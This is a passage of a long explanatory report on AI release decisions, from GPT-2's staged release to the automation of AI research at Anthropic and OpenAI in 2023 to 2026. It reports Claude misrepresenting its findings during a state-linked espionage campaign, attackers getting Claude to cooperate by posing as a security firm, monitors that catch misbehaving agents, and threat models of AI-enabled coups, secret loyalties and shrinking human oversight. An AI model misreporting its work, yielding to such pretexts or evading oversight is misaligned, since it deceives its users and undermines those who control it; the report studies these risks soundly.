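OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had seen no code or instructions for doing so, and no actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

Withholding the model probably doesn't explain this result. When OpenAI reported it, a version half the size and nearly as convincing had been public since August, and anyone who wanted to flood the internet with fake news could have used that. It seems more likely that the danger was smaller than OpenAI had feared, or that spammers had cheaper methods. OpenAI's original caution was not foolish, since it could not have known the credibility scores in February.

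Other groups soon had their own versions of GPT-2. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it, and researchers at the chip company NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Two master's students at Brown University then published their own. By November other groups had released larger language models, and OpenAI kept to its schedule mainly to give the field a complete example of a staged release. But the software company Hugging Face decided not to release its large version, and the makers of a similar system called Grover held theirs back for some months. The delay lasted as long as it did partly because several competent groups chose to cooperate.

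### The arguments for and against

Much of the dispute in 2019 was about whether delaying release achieves anything when others can copy the work. The Brown students published partly to show how easily a malicious person could do the same, which they thought made partial release futile. The Decoder quotes Chip Huyen, then an NVIDIA engineer, who agreed that GPT-2 was too easy to replicate for staged release to be very useful, but thought it might set a precedent. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), defenders of the delay had the more modest aim of buying time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

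*OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in The Gradient, argued that OpenAI was right to withhold the model because fake media had never been so easy to produce and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. It was therefore misleading, the essay argued, to compare the model with image-editing software, which had not ruined photography as evidence. EFF, a digital rights group, criticized OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up, but did not say whether it should have withheld the model. That is a fair criticism of what OpenAI said in February 2019, though the later reports partly addressed it.

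A staged release also fails if the withheld version leaks. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, over the internet and planned to release the weights later. The weights leaked 12 days after access began, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). That left little time for research on the system's social effects, which generally takes at least weeks and sometimes years.

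In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues make a broader case for withholding, with more powerful systems in mind. Like Soares, they point out that a release cannot be undone. They also argue that secrecy slows the groups furthest behind, which may include the most careless and the most malicious, and that each company feels less pressure to skimp on safety when fewer are close to the lead.

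They also rely on what Bostrom and others have called the unilateralist's curse. When several groups can each release something on their own authority, the group that worries least decides for all of them. Suppose ten laboratories independently make the same dangerous discovery, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

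This gives laboratories a reason to consult each other, but it also limits what any one of them can achieve alone. If one laboratory holds back while the other nine are free to publish, the chance falls only to about 61%.

Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that withholding research has drawbacks. Outside researchers cannot find flaws in a system they cannot examine. The benefits of AI also arrive later, though Wasil and colleagues expect the delay to be small. They also admit that concentrating power in the leading companies could be a mistake if those companies are not fairly responsible.

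### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Both sides in the GPT-2 dispute compared AI to computer security. OpenAI called its policy "responsible disclosure", the term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Its critics replied that publishing attacks helps people prepare defences. Shevlane and Dafoe argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that neither side should assume the comparison holds.

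"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) starts from the fact that the same paper can help both attackers and defenders. How much it helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing it from each other, and on whether they can understand and apply it. Publication therefore most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who can use a result but couldn't have discovered it themselves. A national intelligence agency may not need the paper, and a teenager may not be able to follow it.

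Who a publication helps also depends on what it contains. A new insight helps skilled groups that had nearly reached it themselves, code helps less skilled groups, and model weights help anyone who cannot afford to train a model.

Defenders may also already know what is published, or be unable to use it. Even if they can use it, somebody has to find an effective defence and get it to everyone who needs it. That is relatively easy when one company can change its website, and much harder when millions of people have to replace their locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Locksmiths called the researcher, who came from computer security, irresponsible.

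In some fields, researchers have hardly any defences to publish. Shevlane and Dafoe consider what would have happened if scientists had published detailed research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s. The research would have made it easier for India and Pakistan to destroy each other's cities but would not have helped them protect their own, because centrifuge designs are of no use in building bunkers.

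Shevlane and Dafoe expected much misuse of AI to be hard to defend against because it exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone and have money sent to them. People recognize each other by voice, and a software update can't change that habit. Detection helps only up to a point, because an attacker can keep generating text until some of it gets past the detector. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They considered only deliberate misuse and left out the general benefits of science, so a paper that did more harm than good by their measure could still be worth publishing.

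They also rejected the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing, because if everyone reasons this way, everyone publishes. They suggested that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

### A software flaw and a method for self-improvement

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework applies well to self-improving AI, though they do not discuss it. Suppose one researcher finds a security flaw in a popular web browser, and another finds a method that lets an AI system repeatedly improve its own programming ability.

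| Question | Flaw in a browser | Method for self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find it anyway? | Quite possibly, since many people search for flaws | Less likely, if it takes a rare insight and a lot of computing power to test |
| Could they use it if they read about it? | Often, especially if the author includes working code | Only with skilled staff and enough computers |
| What do defenders learn? | Exactly what to repair | How to build better tools of their own |
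| Is there a fix? | A patch removes the flaw | Nothing removes the method |
| How does protection spread? | Browsers update themselves over the internet | Each possible victim has to strengthen its own defences |

Some invented numbers show how much the last two rows matter. A million computers run the browser, and there is a 30% chance that criminals will discover the flaw on their own before anybody repairs it. If the researcher tells nobody, the expected number of exposed computers is 300,000. If the researcher tells the maker, waits for a patch and publishes once 90% of users have installed it, criminals certainly learn of the flaw, but only 100,000 computers are still exposed. More generally, let *p* be the chance that attackers would get the knowledge anyway, and *u* the share of targets that remain exposed after publication. If attackers can use what they read, publishing reduces the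 expected exposure when

*u* < *p*

For the browser, *u* is small because the patch works and spreads quickly. The self-improvement method has no equivalent patch, because it makes the attacker better at finding faults in general and is not itself a fault in anybody's system. Victims can repair each hole the attacker's program finds, but by then the program may have improved and found others. If defenders who read the paper can protect only a tenth of the targets, *u* is 0.9, and publishing helps only if attackers were more than 90% likely to get the method anyway. The researcher also has nobody to warn privately, because the method threatens anyone who owns a computer, whereas a browser flaw can be reported to the browser's one maker.

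Defenders can run the method too. If it needs a building full of computers, a large software company will get much more out of it than a criminal gang, and could search its own products before the gang starts. This would lower *u*, perhaps a great deal. But Shevlane and Dafoe point out that large technology companies are also the defenders most likely to make such discoveries themselves. If they already have the method, they gain little from publication, and most of the benefit goes to people who do not have it.

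A researcher with a self-improvement method therefore has a better case for secrecy than OpenAI had with GPT-2, if the method works and outsiders are not close to finding it. Without testing, the researcher may not know whether either condition holds. A middle course is to give the most exposed defenders access to the system's capabilities without telling them how it works. Anthropic did roughly this in 2026 when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations.

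### Bostrom on openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom treated openness as several separate choices in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). A developer can be open about its source code, scientific findings, data, safety techniques, capabilities or goals without being open about the rest. He thought more openness would mostly do good in the short term.

In the long term, he worried that openness about code and science, and possibly about capabilities, could make the race closer by leaving the leading developers nearer to each other when advanced AI arrives. A developer with a two-year lead can spend a year on a safety measure and still be ahead. If its rivals can copy everything and are a month behind, it would lose the lead by taking that year, and a developer that skipped the measure may win. Openness about safety techniques and goals seemed beneficial to him in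 both the short and the long term.

Like Alexander, Bostrom was mainly thinking of accidents, whereas Shevlane and Dafoe wrote about misuse. A tight race has a mixed effect on misuse. More developers hold similar interim systems, so thieves have more chances to exploit a careless employee. But the gap between a stolen system and the victims' own is also narrower, which reduces the thief's advantage.

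His distinction also suggests that developers could safely announce what their systems can do, without explaining how, more often than they do now. For example, a company could announce that its unreleased system finds security holes better than most professionals, so that defenders would know to hurry. Thieves would also learn where to look, but anyone capable of robbing a leading AI company probably already knows that it has something worth stealing.

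### The reply from computer security

People in computer security are familiar with arguments for secrecy and are generally unconvinced by them. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace their objection to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy steals the design. The mathematician Claude Shannon later restated this principle as "The enemy knows the system being used."

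Hall and colleagues accept that secrecy may well slow down an attacker, who first has to work out how a system functions. But the system's owners come to rely on secrecy. A flaw is there whether or not anyone has published it, and if outsiders cannot look for it, the owners may be the last to find out. Hall and colleagues' main example is anonymized data. Companies including AOL and Netflix published records about their users with the names removed, and researchers then showed how to identify people. Experts had raised doubts earlier, but organizations took the problem seriously only after somebody demonstrated it.

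They see AI companies repeating mistakes that software companies once made with security researchers. The terms of service for many AI products forbid or discourage tests that would reveal weaknesses, and some researchers have been told to remove parts of their findings. Many software companies now pay for reports of flaws. Even so, the security community usually favours a private warning first and publication later.

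I think this reply is strong against some kinds of secrecy and weak against others.

Kerckhoffs wanted a cipher to stay secure even against an enemy who had studied its design. When a company hides how its AI refuses dangerous requests, it is hiding a similar kind of defense, which outsiders would probably improve if they could test it. A method for self-improvement is more like an attacker's tool. Letting more people inspect it may improve the method, but does not protect anyone from its misuse.

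Hall and colleagues recognize part of this difference, writing that the fear of existential risk from spreading AI tools has no parallel in security. For ordinary misuse, they compare AI to encrypted messaging, which criminals use but which also protects journalists and dissidents, and they add that the right answer depends on context. They also cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code becomes safer only if people study it.

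Secrecy can protect a company's competitive position as well as its systems. Hall and colleagues note that companies have long cited trade secrets and innovation when resisting scrutiny, yet the software industry has become more open about security without any sign of collapse. A company that calls its method too dangerous to share is also asking to be the only one that has it. Hibbard made a similar point in 2008, when he wanted AI builders to publish their designs so that the public could watch them.

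### Safety or profit

By 2023 it was hard to tell whether OpenAI was withholding research for safety or for commercial advantage. Its technical report on GPT-4, released that March, left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI cited both competition and the safety implications of large models. Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to share so much in the past.

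OpenAI's finances had changed as well. In 2015 Altman had cited its nonprofit status as a reason to trust it. Fortune (2026) reports that the nonprofit has since given up almost three-quarters of its control to private investors and employees, and that OpenAI has removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings. This doesn't prove that its safety concerns in 2023 were insincere, and Sutskever had already argued for sharing less in 2016, when OpenAI had nothing to sell.

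Publishing can also be profitable. Wasil and colleagues point out that it attracts investors and talented staff, which was Sutskever's reason for doing it. A company may therefore publish a dangerous result for money, or lose money by hiding one, so it is hard to judge a company's motives only from how much it publishes.

What the company withholds is more informative about its motives. Someone trying to prevent misuse would hide whatever a criminal could use and share the rest, especially safety research, while someone protecting a business would hide whatever a rival could use. Both would hide a more efficient training method. But the sources of a company's training data are of little use to a fraudster and of great interest to competitors and copyright lawyers.

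Timing also helps show whether a developer is withholding research to prevent misuse. A developer with that aim has little reason to keep a secret once anyone can download something better. OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 was consistent with this aim, since it released the full model when larger models were already public. If OpenAI kept GPT-4's size secret after others had released stronger models for download, fear of misuse would be a poor explanation.

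A company can also let outsiders check whether its research is dangerous. OpenAI gave outside partners the full GPT-2 while still withholding it from the public, and they were free to conclude that the danger was small. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes that a neutral board choose who gets such early access, so that reviewers need not fear losing it if they criticize the company. Wasil and colleagues suggest that laboratories put unpublished findings in private, time-stamped archives. Researchers could later prove who discovered what, which removes one selfish reason to publish early. If the company eventually opened the archive, outsiders could also see whether a criminal could have used the results it had called dangerous.

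## AI companies automate their own research and keep early systems inside, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because people outside the company might misuse it, but GPT-2 did not help build GPT-3. By 2023 the company was preparing for models that could help build their successors, and that year it published its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the abilities it considers dangerous. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, the framework included a warning about a model that "improves itself, which makes the system more capable of more improvements". By 2026, AI was doing enough of the research at leading companies that they had started measuring how much it did.

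### What Anthropic and OpenAI measure

Anthropic published several figures in June 2026. They measure different things, and the company attached warnings to most of them. Code is "merged" when engineers accept it into the company's main software.

| What Anthropic measured | Result | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits before February 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | A share of the lines is not a share of the work |
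| Code merged per engineer per day | In the second quarter of 2026, 8 times the 2024 figure | Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity |
| Staff estimates of their own output with Mythos Preview | A median of 4 times as much, from 130 people | People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them |
| Speed of a small AI training program after Claude rewrote it | 3 times as fast in May 2025, 52 times in April 2026 | The result depends on how slow the program was to begin with |
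| Choice of the next step in a research session | Better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025, 64% in April 2026 | Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone off course |

The rewriting test shows how good Claude has become at a task with a fixed goal and a clear score. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the same program four times as fast. Claude is much weaker at deciding what to do. When Anthropic repeated the research-session test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, Claude's suggestion was better only about 20% of the time. Another copy of Claude judged the suggestions both times.

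In April 2026 Anthropic also reported on a group of Claude agents that worked on the open alignment problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

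This pattern of strengths raises the risk of misuse. A model that needs a person to choose its problems is still a poor substitute for a research director, but it can help someone break into a computer, because the attacker already has a goal and can usually tell whether the attempt has worked.

In September 2026 Anthropic tried to measure the automation of its AI research and development with a single number. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the company's R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from the research organization Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3 the AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", doing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Anthropic put more than 90% of this work at AL3 or above in August, and none at AL5.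 It put 26% at AL4, up from less than 1% in February.

A supervisor at AL4 has to correct and approve the work but, as *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out, does not have to understand it. The index also depends on how the work is divided up and graded. Anthropic built it from internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work. Even a perfect count would not show whether the remaining human work was important, since a company could reach 95% and still need the people who do the other 5%.

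In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and choose the priorities. OpenAI defined this category itself and also judged that its system met the definition. Its next milestone is an AI researcher by March 2028, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes OpenAI as saying it is "making strong progress" toward it.

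### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The most thorough outside check so far comes from Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests what AI systems can do. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. In METR's view, Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that was too small and whose questions were too coarse. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research during the interim stage, before fully automating it.

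In its next risk report, in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). By then METR's researchers had begun an 11-week investigation at the company. They interviewed staff and saw data on training, computing power and models that Anthropic had not released.

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, reports that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, making about two years of progress in one. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range for this estimate as 1.3 to 3 times. On an index that combines many test results into one score, the speedup was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence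 interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not explain the change. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, instead of 1.9 times.

In informal Slack polls in October, employees using the best internal model gave a much higher average estimate, saying it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence because people had answered without much thought and one person's productivity is not the same as the company's. The difference between 12 and 2 is also a good reason to distrust the surveys that other companies publish.

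METR was also unsure about its figure. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But progress could speed up further as AI takes over more of the research.

Outsiders could hardly have detected the acceleration. From the public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at its earlier pace. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this argument fails once the internal models are included. Anthropic estimated the acceleration at 1.7 in its documentation for the model Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate was higher because it included newer, unreleased systems.

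Readers still have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removals in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He admitted that withholding them made METR's work harder to check.

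OpenAI had expressed nearly the opposite worry in December 2025, when it wrote that recursive self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers did not share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). The two positions are compatible up to a point, because the public needs to know how fast the research is going, while rivals want to know how to go faster. But much of the evidence about speed apparently also reveals methods, so Anthropic could not easily inform the public without helping its rivals.

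### Faster research without a self-sustaining loop

Recursive self-improvement requires each new model to speed up research more than the last one did, by enough to make up for problems getting harder. A company can double its research speed without starting this self-sustaining process. Suppose a model doubles a research team's speed, and the team uses the time saved to build a better model. If the better model also doubles their speed compared with working unaided, the team stays at twice its original pace.

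Nobody has demonstrated that AI companies' research runs without people. Anthropic's index shows no fully autonomous work, and the company's researchers told METR that progress comes mainly from AI assisting people. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

People also slow the process down. Anthropic reports that its engineers now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a fifth of a job still takes as long as before, doing the rest instantly makes the whole job only five times as fast.

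By the same reasoning, eight times as much code could mean far less than eight times as much progress. Thomas Kwa of METR has modelled what the figure implies for research, though some of his colleagues disagree with him. A comment on his model gives the example of engineers who spend half their time coding and half on other work that has to keep up with it. Even if coding took no time, they could finish only twice as many projects and would need only twice as much code. If they produce eight times as much, a lot of it must be code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

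Other limits may matter more later. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organization, told Transformer that a shortage of computing power was the strongest objection to the idea of runaway improvement in software. Ege Erdil, whose company Mechanize makes training data for automating software engineering, thought AI also needed a lot of information about the real world that it could not get by reasoning. Davidson was less sure that this would hold back AI research in particular, because AI companies can produce the relevant data by recording how their researchers work.

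METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But it had little confidence in this conclusion, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation. Experts at a July 2025 workshop were divided. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on the workshop from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), records that some of them saw the use of AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. The report still recommends preparing for a major surprise.

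Misuse is possible before this question is settled. Anthropic's researchers were still choosing the experiments when Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious security holes in important software during the first weeks of a defensive project. The company gave selected organizations access to the model so that they could repair the holes, but an attacker could have used the same list to break into the software.

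### Thresholds in the companies' safety frameworks

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each have a policy that lists dangerous abilities and what the company will do when a model acquires them. All three lists include automated AI research. The table gives the thresholds in the versions in force in mid-2025.

| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | A model can do the entire work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |
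| OpenAI | A model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Research is fully automatic, or a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
| Anthropic | A model can do the whole job of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | AI progress accelerates dramatically, to about two years' worth in one |

Of the three companies, Google DeepMind was the most explicit about misuse, warning about people obtaining powerful models unsafely. OpenAI mainly feared that new dangers would appear faster than it could detect them and respond.

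The companies' plans for preventing theft were more alike, and all called for stronger security as the models improved. Google DeepMind recommended protection against criminal gangs and insiders at the lower threshold, and against routine operations by the most capable states at the higher one. Anthropic's requirements rose in much the same way. OpenAI also required strong security at its lower threshold, and at the higher one it would stop development until it had worked out adequate safeguards.

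*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* proposed more concrete thresholds for the whole industry. A company reaches the first when giving up its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. It reaches the second when agents could improve to catastrophic abilities quickly, for instance within a year, using less than 100 times the computing power of a leading training run and help from only a few people with ordinary technical skills.

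The second threshold comes close to describing a thief's circumstances. A stolen copy of today's best model would be out of date in a few months, but a stolen system beyond the threshold might keep improving without any expert researchers. *Bare Minimum Mitigations* therefore recommends security that can withstand insiders and very well-funded attackers. It warns that this security would take years of effort to put in place, so a company that starts only when a model crosses the threshold will probably be too late.

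It can also be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, read the November report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already passed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. McCandlish promised Anthropic would publish its own view in the following weeks. An estimate of 1.9 with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 does not settle whether the pace of progress has doubled, and the security of a system worth stealing should not depend on the answer.

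### How long an interim stage might last

These thresholds don't specify how long a system would stay between them, but METR's "time horizon", the best-known measure of AI progress, gives a rough way to estimate it. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Anthropic, the time horizon of the best models has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. METR's January 2026 estimate of the doubling time was shorter, at 89 days.

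The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose a system becomes worth misusing when its time horizon reaches 16 hours, and reaches full capability at 2,000 hours, about a year of work. It then has to improve by a factor of

2,000 ÷ 16 = 125 ≈ 2⁷

which takes about seven doublings.

| Time per doubling | Length of the interim stage | Growth of the time horizon in four months |
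|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 20 months | 2.6 times |
| 4 months | 28 months | 2 times |
| 7 months | 49 months | 1.5 times |

The third column matters because some companies release their model weights for anyone to download. If these open models are four months behind the best closed ones, criminals would have their own 16-hour system four months after the leading company did, without stealing anything. Keeping the first such system secret would give defenders those four months to prepare. During the remaining 16 to 45 months of the interim stage, stealing a closed system would put a thief four months ahead of the open models. With task length doubling every four months, the stolen system could handle tasks twice as long as a free one could.

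The lead grows if companies keep their models internal for longer. If a company uses a model privately for six months before releasing it, and open models are four months behind released ones, the gap between internal and open models is ten months. If time horizons double every four months, the best internal system would have a time horizon nearly six times as long as the best open one.

These numbers are unreliable. METR's tests cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and the entire interim stage in this example is above that limit. Both end points are guesses, and some kinds of misuse started long ago, because a model can write a fraudulent letter that would take a person ten minutes. The doublings may also speed up as AI does more of the research. If the first took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the interim stage would last about 21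 months instead of 28.

### What 25 researchers expected

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger asked 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere whether companies would keep such systems to themselves (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). Twenty identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and 17 expected systems with advanced coding or research abilities to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments.

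Both numbers are higher than the study's own charts show. *Comprehension Audits* counts only 14 researchers in one chart who ranked the risk as serious or primary. Another chart covers the 20 people who gave a clear answer about release. Ten expected companies to keep these models internal, four expected public release and six thought it would depend on the company or circumstances. Even adding those six to the ten gives 16, not 17. The differences may arise because Field identified the main themes by hand, while Claude sorted the answers for the charts.

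The sample was not random either. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 10 of the 25 who took part came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. People who think about self-improving AI are probably more likely to agree to an hour-long interview about it. The study is better evidence of how these people reason than of how many researchers share their views.

The researchers interviewed expected secrecy mainly because of competition and scarce computing power, rather than to prevent misuse. In 12 interviews, they said that selling such a model would help competitors. In ten, they said that computing power was short and that chips serving customers are not available for research. One participant guessed that $100,000 of computing might do the work of AI researchers who cost $1,000,000. At that price, renting out the model would be worthwhile only if customers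 paid very well. Security or the spread of dangerous abilities came up in only six interviews. Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, calls the point at which private use becomes more valuable than sales an "incentive flip".

Others thought AI companies could not afford to keep their best models internal, because they have to keep raising money and investors want to see revenue. In 2025 most of the people Transformer spoke to believed that companies' best internal models were only one release ahead of the public ones. Erdil thought companies were not releasing better models because they did not have any.

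METR's report shows that models the public had not seen were already speeding up Anthropic's research. This does not prove him wrong, because the unreleased models it describes finished training between July and October 2026, and a company always has some models that it is still testing. A company can also sell a smaller model and keep the stronger one for itself. One participant expected this partly because competitors can train their own models on the answers of any model that is for sale.

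### Misuse by insiders

When a company keeps a system inside, its employees and managers are the only people who can misuse it without breaking in. They may also have a version with fewer restrictions than customers get.

A company can do a lot to stop an individual employee from misusing its AI. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents running at any one time on its main internal platform, and an automatic monitor checked every action before the agents carried it out. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. A second system reviewed the agents' records afterwards and flagged about 100,000 a week, of which about 50 went to a person. Anthropic designed these systems to catch misbehaving agents, but they could also catch an employee directing agents to rob somebody, if the case was among the 50 sent to a person.

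The company's leaders are a harder problem, because they also run the monitor. *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Davidson and two colleagues at Forethought published in 2025, describes how a few such people might use AI to take over a country. In the past, anyone who seized power needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to cooperate, but AI could eventually do their work. A leader might then rely on AI systems that were openly loyal to him, or a developer might build secret loyalties into systems that other people would use. A small group might also have exclusive access to AI that was very good at hacking, planning or designing weapons.

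A coup would probably require a system near the end of the interim stage. A company's leaders could misuse a system in smaller ways much earlier, such as by reading a competitor's email, trading on what they found or running a campaign of personalized messages against a regulator. These would require only a capable system and a few people willing to use it.

Automation may also remove people who would object. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), from the safety organization Apollo Research, describes how internal AI systems first work alongside human researchers and then gradually reduce the researchers' involvement and oversight. A project that needs twenty researchers instead of a thousand has fewer people who might notice something wrong and tell a journalist, and it can choose them more carefully.

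*Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* recommended watching for early signs that AI was speeding up AI progress, and having outside oversight and information security in place by the time those signs appeared. If METR is right about the doubling, one of them has appeared.

### Does delaying release concentrate power?

A company that keeps the best automated AI researcher to itself can use it to build a better one, while everyone else works with whatever the company chooses to sell. Researchers in six interviews worried about this kind of concentration of power, and one thought the first to get there might gain permanent control over AI development. If so, delaying an interim system's release to keep it from criminals would also give its owners a permanent lead.

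OpenAI's founders made a similar argument in 2015, and the main reply, that release also helps criminals and careless developers, has not changed much either. There is now a further reason to doubt that release would spread power very widely. It would give others the same model but not the same computing power. If a company publishes a model and keeps running 30,000 copies for its own research, while a university can afford to run only 30, the company still has a thousand times as many AI researchers.

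However, a company could let government testers and independent evaluators use a system without releasing it to everyone. They would not be as powerful as the system's owner, but they would at least know what the owner had. Nearly all of Field and colleagues' participants favoured some form of transparency, but they were divided over whether governments should set fixed limits. One participant said that the more precisely a government defines a limit, the less it has to do with the runaway improvement that people are worried about.

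The argument about concentrated power supports disclosing what a system can do more strongly than it supports releasing the weights. Governments cannot ask what a company's hacking system is for if they do not know it exists, whereas a stranger who downloads the weights can do little to restrain a company with far more computers.

Governments can concentrate power too. Field reports that the United States temporarily suspended access to Claude Mythos in 2026. A state that decides who may use such a system may well keep it for itself, and its secret service, unlike a company, has no investors to answer to.

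### Legal duties on internal use

Many proposed safeguards take effect when a company releases a product. *Comprehension Audits* points out that such rules do not address the risks of automated AI research, since a company can run a system for months without releasing it.

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model will evade oversight. The framework must also explain how they protect unreleased model weights from theft or tampering by insiders or outsiders. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must send the state's Office of Emergency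 Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers.

SB 53 leaves much of the judgment to the companies, which write their own frameworks and may remove trade secrets from the published version. The law also defines catastrophe narrowly, as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and only if it happens in certain ways, such as a model helping to make biological weapons or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. If an executive personally directs a model to break into a rival's computers, the attack seems to fall outside that definition, although ordinary criminal law would still apply.

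The European Union's main AI law is less clear about systems that a company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) finds that some of the law's provisions seem to cover them. But the law also exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. A company that uses an unreleased model to build the next one could argue that this exemption applies.

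## Misuse, theft and accidents with unreleased systems, 2025 and 2026

In 2000 Goertzel worried less about evil AI than about evil people with AI. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes misuse of this kind by a group that the company believed was working for the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, a programming tool on general sale, so it did not need to steal a system. It attacked about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

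This was misuse of a released system. People picked the victims, and they got Claude to cooperate partly by pretending to be a security firm testing defences. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret it had uncovered, so its users had to check its claims. Anthropic published few technical details, and outsiders have mostly had to trust its account.

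If an ordinary product could do this much, a stronger unreleased system might do more. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each announced a model whose hacking abilities they considered too dangerous to sell to everyone.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected organizations. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the model's skill at security came from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. Anthropic had not built it for hacking, but its staff did use it to speed up their research, so the model counts as an interim stage of self-improving AI if the definition allows people in the improvement loop.

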